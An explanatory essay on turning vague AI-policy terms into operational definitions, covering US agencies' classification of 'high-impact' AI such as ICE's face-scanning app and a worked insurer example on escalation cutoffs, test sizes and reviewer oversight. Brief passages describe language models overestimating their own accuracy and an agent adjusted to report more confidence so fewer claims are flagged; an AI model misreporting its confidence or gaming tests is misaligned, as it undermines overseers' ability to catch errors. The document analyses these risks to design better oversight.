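Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. An agent photographs someone's face or fingerprints, and another DHS agency's systems compare the images with government records and return possible matches. The app draws on a database of 1.2 billion images (Bloomberg, *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database*, 2026). ICE doesn't let people refuse a scan, and DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

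The app falls into a category presumed to be high-impact, because ICE uses it for biometric identification in law enforcement. If an agent detains someone because of a match, the match is also a principal basis for a decision that clearly affects that person's liberty. ICE classed the app as high-impact rather than arguing that the agent makes the decision and the app only informs it.

ICE then had to follow the seven practices. It began using the app on 20 May 2025, less than seven weeks after OMB issued the memo. In January 2026, DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* still listed the testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, fail-safe, appeal process and user feedback as in progress. By then, ICE had used the app for eight months without finishing its pre-deployment testing. OMB also requires an impact assessment before deployment, but agencies had until April 2026 to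 document that they had followed the practices.

By 3 April, ICE had to finish the work, obtain a waiver, qualify for the pilot exemption or stop using the app. FedScoop described the app as still in use that month, but DHS didn't publish an updated inventory until July, so for three months the public couldn't tell whether ICE had complied. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had generally filled in the safeguard entries for its high-impact uses by then.

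ICE put the app in the right category, so the definition worked well here. The weakness was that a missed deadline doesn't automatically involve anyone outside the agency. DHS left a clearer record under the 2024 memo. DHS (2024) reported that 24 of its 29 deployed rights- or safety-impacting uses complied, and FedScoop reported that OMB approved short extensions for five. The 2025 memo has no procedure for extensions.

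DHS reached the opposite conclusion about another ICE tool, ELITE, which uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants. ELITE was one of 46 active uses for which DHS had rebutted the presumption that they were high-impact by January, compared with 51 it classed as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS argued that ELITE produces only "normalized address data" and that this isn't a principal basis for any decision. But officers may use an address to decide where to go, and a wrong one could send them to a stranger's home. Whether the address is a principal basis depends on how carefully officers check it first, which DHS's explanation doesn't cover.

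### When an official reviews the AI's work

The fullest official interpretation of "principal basis" comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, by OPM director Kupor (2026), advises agencies that an output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's own review then justifies the decision. OPM consulted OMB, but these are OPM's views and not formal OMB determinations.

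Kupor calls this test "functional, not formal." A use is high-impact if officials approve the AI's output without checking the underlying record, or if their written reason for rejecting someone only restates the AI's reason. An inspector can check for the second by comparing the two reasons, which makes the guidance much easier to apply than the memo.

OPM's reading also has problems. OPM assumes that either the AI or the official supplies the justification, but the memo's wording allows a decision to have more than one principal basis. The reading also requires that officials be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone, and it is hard to know whether they would after seeing the AI's answer. The European experiment with hiring and banking professionals gives good reason to doubt that they would.

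If an official reads every application, the AI also saves little time. With 600 applicants and ten minutes to read each file properly, the reading would take 100 hours. But if the official reads only the AI's summaries, the tool should count as high-impact. OPM is more lenient about software that scores candidates, because it lets an official review how a score was derived "in summary form" before certifying it.

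In January 2026 ICE began using GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés. It classed the tool as high-impact and had retired it by July. Under OPM's lenient guidance, another agency could use a similar tool without the seven practices if its scores were traceable and an official certified them.

### Should agencies classify their own systems?

Agencies know best how their staff use a system, and the same software can be harmless in one office but dangerous in another. The Department of Energy was probably right to reclassify Copilot, a general office assistant. Too much caution also has drawbacks. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* reports that the government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, and that agencies were avoiding AI because they read the high-impact standard too broadly. Agencies also sometimes use their discretion to be stricter. In July, DHS reclassified a tool used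 by airport security staff as high-impact.

The main argument against self-classification is that the agency deciding whether a system is high-impact also has to do the extra work if it is. In the same July update, DHS downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard entries it had already filled in. ICE moved a licence-plate reader that had been operating since September 2025 back to "pilot" and deleted its entries too. Both changes may have good explanations, but DHS hasn't published them, so outsiders can't judge them.

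Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called OPM's guidance generally a positive step. But he said in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool can greatly affect an outcome and still avoid the high-impact label. He and OPM agree that the label doesn't prohibit anything. That considerably weakens the case for discretion in applying it, because the seven practices are flexible enough that an agency loses little by following them for a borderline system.

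Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested to FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover the search engine an official uses to find a file. OMB could use Friedler's question to decide which systems need a published explanation, and keep "principal basis" as the test for which need all seven practices.

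OMB also needs a way to find incorrect classifications. Some commenters on the draft 2024 memo wanted agencies' funding to depend on compliance, but OMB (2024) didn't think that was necessary. A milder option would be to let each rebuttal take effect only once the agency has published its reasons, and to have it expire after a year, as an uncertified waiver should. OMB could then check a random sample of rebuttals. If 11 of the 110 current rebuttals were wrong, a sample of 20 would include at least one about 90% of the time.

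## A worked example: drafting the three definitions for one organisation

Like federal agencies under OMB's memo, many companies that use AI have a policy full of general terms and must work out for themselves what those terms require.

Suppose an insurer that sells home and travel cover uses an AI agent to settle 10,000 claims a day. The insurer and all its figures are invented, but the arrangement is realistic. ManyPets, a pet insurer, puts all its claims through an AI agent, and 55% of them have no human involvement, according to Insurance Post's *ManyPets sends all claims through AI agent*. The invented insurer's AI policy has three clauses:

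- Staff must promptly escalate significant risks to customers.
- The company must adequately test the agent before every update.
- People must have meaningful oversight of the agent's decisions.

Each clause needs the seven parts of an operational definition, and fairly simple arithmetic supplies most of the numbers.

### When to escalate

The insurer's monitoring software issues about 1,000 warnings a year about unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in refused flood claims. Nearly all have harmless causes, but occasionally the agent is making the same mistake on thousands of claims. When staff escalate a warning, an incident team spends a day on it, which costs £4,000. A mistake that nobody catches in time does about £2 million of damage.

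If *p* is the probability that a warning is real, ignoring it costs *p* × £2,000,000 on average, and escalating it costs £4,000. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when:

*p* > 4,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.002, or 0.2%

In general, staff should escalate when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss that review would avert. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model and cites versions going back to 1977.

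A cutoff of one in 500 is much lower than most people would choose by instinct. Someone who is 99% sure that a warning is a false alarm should still escalate it. The cutoff rises if review is less effective. If the incident team could prevent only 80% of the damage, it would avert £1.6 million, and the cutoff would be one in 400.

The £2 million should also include customers' losses in full, as well as the insurer's own costs, such as fines and legal fees. When the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, it saves money at the customer's expense, so a formula that counted only the insurer's costs would leave out most of the harm.

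The formula also needs a reasonably accurate probability. Suppose 900 of the year's warnings each have a 0.05% chance of being real and the other 100 each have a 1% chance. The table shows what happens if staff get these probabilities wrong, assuming the incident team prevents all the damage when staff call it.

| Staff's estimates | Warnings escalated | Cost of escalating | Expected damage from the rest | Total |
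|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | £0.4 million | £0.9 million | £1.3 million |
| Ten times too low | 0 | £0 | £2.9 million | £2.9 million |
| Ten times too high | 1,000 | £4 million | £0 | £4 million |

Each error more than doubles the cost. Excessive caution is more expensive here, but that would change if an uncaught mistake caused £3 million of damage instead of £2 million.

The agent is an unreliable source for these estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight language models tasks such as predicting loan approvals, then asked each model whether to act on its answer or pass it to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed greatly in how readily they escalated. Some tended to act on answers only about 54% likely to be right, while others usually escalated answers 90% likely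 to be right.

Averages can hide this problem. One model estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On some loan applications it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained another model to calculate the expected costs before deciding, and it then made almost perfect decisions, but only when it was given the likely accuracy of its answers. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly only about 84% of the time.

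Staff can't judge a probability of 0.2% by feel either, and records take years to help, since 1,000 warnings at that level would include only about two real ones. So the insurer's analysts look through old cases for signs that usually put the probability above 0.2%, and write those signs into the policy. Koessler and colleagues recommended much the same approach when they proposed using risk estimates to set capability thresholds. The new clause reads:

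> A warning is a significant risk if there is more than a 0.2% chance that the agent is making the same error on many claims. Staff must assume the chance is above 0.2% if refusals of any type of claim have risen by a fifth in a week, if reviewers have reversed three similar decisions in a day, or if nobody has shown within four hours that the warning is false. The duty manager then calls the incident team, which can stop the agent from refusing that type of claim. The chief risk officer recalculates the 0.2% cutoff every January.

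The four-hour limit works like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, with a longer deadline because a late insurance payment is less urgent than a possible break-in.

### How much testing is enough

For the testing clause, the insurer first defines a failure as refusing a valid claim or underpaying one by more than £100. The board will accept a failure rate of up to 0.1%, which is ten customers a day.

Suppose the agent fails at a rate *p* and testers give it *n* independent claims. The chance that it gets every one right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the agent would get through 1,000 claims without a failure 37% of the time, so a clean run of 1,000 is weak evidence. It would get through 3,000 only 5% of the time. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, testers set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

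(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After about 3,000 trials without a failure, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a more precise figure of about 2,995. Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it back to 1975 in the medical literature.

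A test that allows no failures will often reject good agents. An agent that fails on 0.02% of claims, a fifth of the limit, would have a 45% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 claims. If the insurer instead tests 4,750 claims and allows one failure, it gets the same 95% confidence, and the good agent's chance of passing rises from 55% to about 75%.

The insurer has to choose between these tests before it sees any results, and it has to limit retries. An agent at the 0.1% limit has a 5% chance of passing, but if developers try ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). Lonkar recommends keeping a final set of test cases sealed and says nobody should relax a limit after seeing the errors.

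This arithmetic fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the testers write 30 claims and make 100 versions of each by changing the names and amounts. An agent that handles one version of a burst-pipe claim correctly will probably handle the other 99 as well. The test is then closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the highest plausible failure rate is closer to 10% than 0.1%.

The arithmetic also fails if the test claims don't resemble real ones. Suppose a fifth of real claims include handwritten receipts, and the agent fails on 2% of those but on nothing else. It would fail 40 customers a day. A test of only typed documents would miss these failures, even with a million claims, because extra trials only add confidence about the kind of claim tested.

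Even a representative sample can hide a problem with one type of claim. Lonkar recommends a separate limit for each critical kind of error, so that good results elsewhere can't offset it. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% for any one type of claim, the insurer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. To be 95% confident about five types at once, it would need about 4,600 of each, or 23,000 in total. Because this takes so many trials, the insurer could reasonably reserve this testing for the types where a mistake does the most damage, such as claims from people whose homes are uninhabitable.

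Finally, the testers need to know the right answers. If claims handlers make mistakes on 1% of files, nearly 50 of the 4,750 "correct" answers will be wrong, and the test allows only one failure. Someone senior therefore has to check every claim on which the agent and the handler disagree, although this won't catch claims where both made the same mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a study reports none.

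The new clause reads:

> The company has adequately tested an update if the agent decides 4,750 past claims with no more than one failure. The audit team picks the claims at random from the previous 30 days and keeps them hidden from the developers. Claims handlers decide each claim without seeing the agent's answer, and a senior handler rules on every difference. If the agent fails the test, the next attempt uses new claims, and the chief risk officer must approve any third attempt. The previous version stays in use until the new one passes. The board reviews the limit every year.

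At six minutes a claim, the handlers' part of the test takes 475 hours. An insurer that updates its agent every week will want to exempt minor changes, and will then need to define "minor".

### How many reviewers oversight takes

The cutoff formula also shows which individual claims a person should review. Six minutes of a reviewer's time costs £4, and a wrong decision costs the customer £200 on average, so the cutoff is 4 ÷ 200 = 2%. Reviewers make mistakes too, so Lonkar's version of the rule raises the cutoff by the chance that a claim is still wrong after review. If that chance is 1%, the agent should flag claims that it has more than a 3% chance of getting wrong.

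Suppose 4% of claims meet that condition. The daily workload is:

10,000 × 0.04 = 400 claims, and 400 × 6 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

A person can do perhaps six hours of careful review a day, so seven reviewers have 42 hours between them. Seven are still too few, because claims arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models review as a queue. In that model, the average wait depends partly on a congestion factor, ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' time that the work requires.

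| Reviewers | Hours available | Share of time required (ρ) | Congestion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 54 | 74% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 48 | 83% | 5 |
| 7 | 42 | 95% | 20 |
| 6 | 36 | 111% | None: the backlog grows by 40 claims a day |

On these figures, hiring an eighth reviewer would cut the average wait by more than three-quarters.

An understaffed insurer will probably shorten its reviews rather than let the backlog grow forever. Three reviewers can clear all 400 claims if they spend 2.7 minutes on each, and the insurer can still report that a person reviewed every flagged claim. Bartolucci and Vivo show that busy reviewers also have a sensible reason to skip more cases, because each minute spent on one case delays all the others. In one of their illustrations, when risky cases became more common, the risk at which a case was worth checking rose from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers skipped cases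 they would previously have checked.

Cigna, a US health insurer, appears to have taken this much further. According to ProPublica, its doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor formally made every decision, but Cigna's system let them reject claims without opening the patient's file. The denials took about 100 hours in total, whereas six minutes on each would have taken about 30,000 hours. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that in March 2025 a judge allowed part of a proposed class action over the system to proceed. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their joint stipulation in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna Corp.* (2026).

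But more review can reduce accuracy. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that sending cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. If the agent gets 97% of flagged claims right and the reviewers get 95% right, review adds mistakes. The insurer therefore has to measure its reviewers' accuracy, including how often they change a correct decision.

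The new clause reads:

> People have meaningful oversight if a trained reviewer decides every flagged claim with the whole file open and the authority to change the result. The agent must flag every claim that it has more than a 3% chance of getting wrong. The head of claims employs enough reviewers that flagged claims take up no more than 80% of their time, and no reviewer decides more than 60 claims a day. The audit team adds ten old claims with known errors to the queue each day. If reviewers catch fewer than 80% of those errors in a month, the agent may not refuse claims until the chief risk officer has approved a remedy. If a flagged claim of £500 or less has waited two working days, the insurer pays it in full. The board reviews these figures every year.

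The payment rule shifts the cost of understaffing from customers to the insurer. The insurer will also pay some fraudulent claims as a result, which is why the rule covers only claims up to £500. Larger claims still have to wait for a reviewer, so the staffing requirement matters most for them.

### Trying out the wording

All three clauses look exact, but their drafters can't easily judge whether they are, because they already know what they meant. A better test is to give the text to two people who didn't write it and see whether they apply it the same way.

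The insurer asks a claims manager and a compliance officer to sort 100 past warnings under the escalation clause, without talking to each other.

| | Officer would escalate | Officer would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager would escalate** | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| **Manager would not** | 8 | 66 | 74 |
| **Total** | 26 | 74 | 100 |

They agree on 84 of the 100, which sounds good. But most warnings are harmless, so two people who escalated 26 warnings each at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes it as the proportion of agreement that remains after removing agreement by chance:

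κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Both would escalate by chance in 0.26 × 0.26 = 6.8% of cases, and neither would in 0.74 × 0.74 = 54.8%. Chance agreement is therefore about 61.5%, and:

κ = (0.84 − 0.615) ÷ (1 − 0.615) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Inter-rater reliability of three standardized functional tests*, a medical paper, uses a scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "good". Kappa also depends on how common the category is. If the two had agreed on escalating only two warnings and still disagreed on 16, they would still have agreed 84% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.11. The insurer should therefore look at the raw counts too. Of the 34 warnings that at least one of the two wanted to escalate, they agreed on only 18. For the other 16, whether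 the incident team got a call would depend on who was on duty.

The disagreements are more useful than the score, because they show what to fix. In 12 of the 16, the agent had repeatedly asked customers for documents they had already sent. The manager counted this as an error, and the officer didn't because the agent had refused nothing. The other four turned on how many claims were "many". So the insurer adds two sentences:

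> An error includes any request or delay that leaves a customer without money they are owed for more than ten working days. "Many" means 50 or more.

The two then sort another 100 warnings, since they have already discussed the first set. This time they agree on 92, with four disagreements in each direction, and kappa is about 0.79. Because each score is based on only 100 cases, the plausible range is about 0.40 to 0.77 for the first and 0.65 to 0.93 for the second. The wording has probably improved, but the insurer can't be sure by how much.

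People can disagree about how to apply a policy even when its wording is clear. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined people who rated chatbot replies for safety. Some misunderstood the task and marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had behaved badly. Others disagreed about whether a chatbot that changed the subject had done enough, because the policy was unclear on that point. Training can correct the first problem, but the second can only be fixed by adding a sentence to the policy.

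### Research on ambiguous rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a large scale, with AI models as the readers, in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models and asked five AI models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed with one another on more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that required replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed on more than 85%.

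They then had an AI model rewrite five of the most disputed rules. To simulate different readers, they told one model to judge each conversation in 12 ways, based on principles that courts use to interpret laws, such as reading a text narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 judgments agree, 0.41 when they split 11 to 1, and 1 when they split evenly. Here are three of the results, averaged over 5,000 new conversations.

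| Original rule | Disagreement | Rewritten rule | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other listed rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe anyone's privacy, property or other listed rights | 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone torture, slavery or cruelty | 0.027 |

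Small edits made the readers more consistent but may also have changed what the rules mean. For example, a reply about gardening obeys the new version of the last rule because it doesn't promote torture, but it arguably breaks the old version because it doesn't oppose torture either. Most of the seven people who checked the rewrites for He and colleagues saw no substantial change in meaning, but the researchers still warn that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule does what its author intended. The insurer could get perfect agreement by telling staff to escalate every warning, but it would then spend £4 million a year on false alarms.

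He and his colleagues also found that readers usually agreed more when told how to interpret a rule, even if its text stayed the same. The insurer could apply this just by adding one sentence that tells staff to read unclear words in the customer's favour.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found that asking an AI model to rate how vague a clause is, without working through cases, works poorly. In the study, people of different political views applied 20 university free-speech policies, written for the research, to 20 real controversies. An AI model's direct ratings of vagueness had little relation to how much those people disagreed. In a set of policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse order. Having AI models play different stakeholders and judge specific cases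 worked better, though the correlation with human disagreement was only moderate (0.48). Simulated readers could therefore help the insurer find doubtful cases, but its own staff should still sort them.

The insurer shouldn't assume that leaving a clause vague on purpose, as some committees do, will help everyone agree to it. Dong and colleagues studied public discussions of ride-hailing and climate policy and found no sign that ambiguous proposals won wider support. In a separate set of group discussions in the UK, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" answers and won over hardly any opponents. The participants were members of the public rather than managers negotiating a policy, so the findings may not apply directly to the insurer.

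Better evidence comes from real disputes over rules. Hall and Paschal (2026), in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, studied 10,000 contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and written rules decide who wins. They had an AI model grade each contract for ten kinds of flaw. Given one contract that ended in a dispute and one that didn't, their system picked out the disputed one about three times in four. The best predictors were a vague central question, doubt about which person or organisation counted, and no named source for settling the answer. The insurer's testing clause has the last of these flaws, because it doesn't specify which records show that a past claim was valid. But events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for, so better wording might prevent fewer disputes than these results suggest.

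### Gaming, exceptions and changes

Each clause relies on proxies, and people under pressure to meet a target often find ways to improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

| What the insurer measures | How someone could game it | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of harm | Write down 0.19% | Estimates cluster just below 0.2% |
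| Failures in the test | Train the agent on very similar claims | Customers' complaints rise after an update that passed |
| Claims per reviewer | Open each file but don't read it | Reviewers miss the planted errors |
| Share of claims flagged | Adjust the agent so that it reports more confidence | Errors turn up among claims it didn't flag |

The last of these is the most dangerous, because nobody normally looks at the 96% of claims that the agent doesn't flag, and fewer flags look like progress. The audit team should therefore check 50 randomly chosen unflagged claims a day, which takes five hours. If it finds no errors among the 1,000 it checks in a month, the rule of three gives a failure rate below 0.3%. That is too imprecise to confirm the 0.1% limit, but the checks would quickly reveal a serious problem.

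Exact wording can make gaming easier because it shows people how far they can go. Hall and Paschal mention that staff at Meta put enormous effort into content rules, and people then posted content that exposed the gaps, sometimes deliberately. The insurer can limit this by adding to its rules a standard that requires staff to escalate any warning that plainly threatens many customers, even if it shows none of the listed signs. That clause should only add escalations. If staff could also use it to avoid escalating a warning that met the cutoff, they would again be arguing about what "significant" means.

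The insurer will also need exceptions to its normal rules, though customers can keep some protection while these apply. After a big storm, it might receive 30,000 claims in a day, and if 4% were flagged, review would take 120 hours. An exception could let the insurer pay small claims without review. A bug might also make the agent refuse valid claims, and the repair couldn't wait for a 475-hour test. A second exception could let the insurer install the repair as long as a person approved every refusal until the test was done.

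The chief risk officer should grant each exception in writing, with an end date no more than seven days away. The insurer should also count the exceptions. If it needs one every month, it is in practice following a different policy, and the board should decide whether to adopt that policy.

The head of claims shouldn't be able to change the definitions alone, because that person's budget pays for the reviewers, and raising the flagging cutoff until only 2% of claims qualified would immediately halve the workload. The head of claims can propose changes, but any that loosen a definition should need approval from the board's risk committee, and none should apply to a test or warning already under way. The chief risk officer can tighten a definition immediately, since a mistake in that direction mostly costs money and is easy to reverse.

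Before the committee votes, the audit team should apply the old and new wording to the same 100 past cases and list every case where the result differs. Committee members may find it hard to tell whether "more than 3%" or "more than 5%" is the right cutoff, but they will find it much easier to decide whether someone should have looked at a particular family's flood claim.
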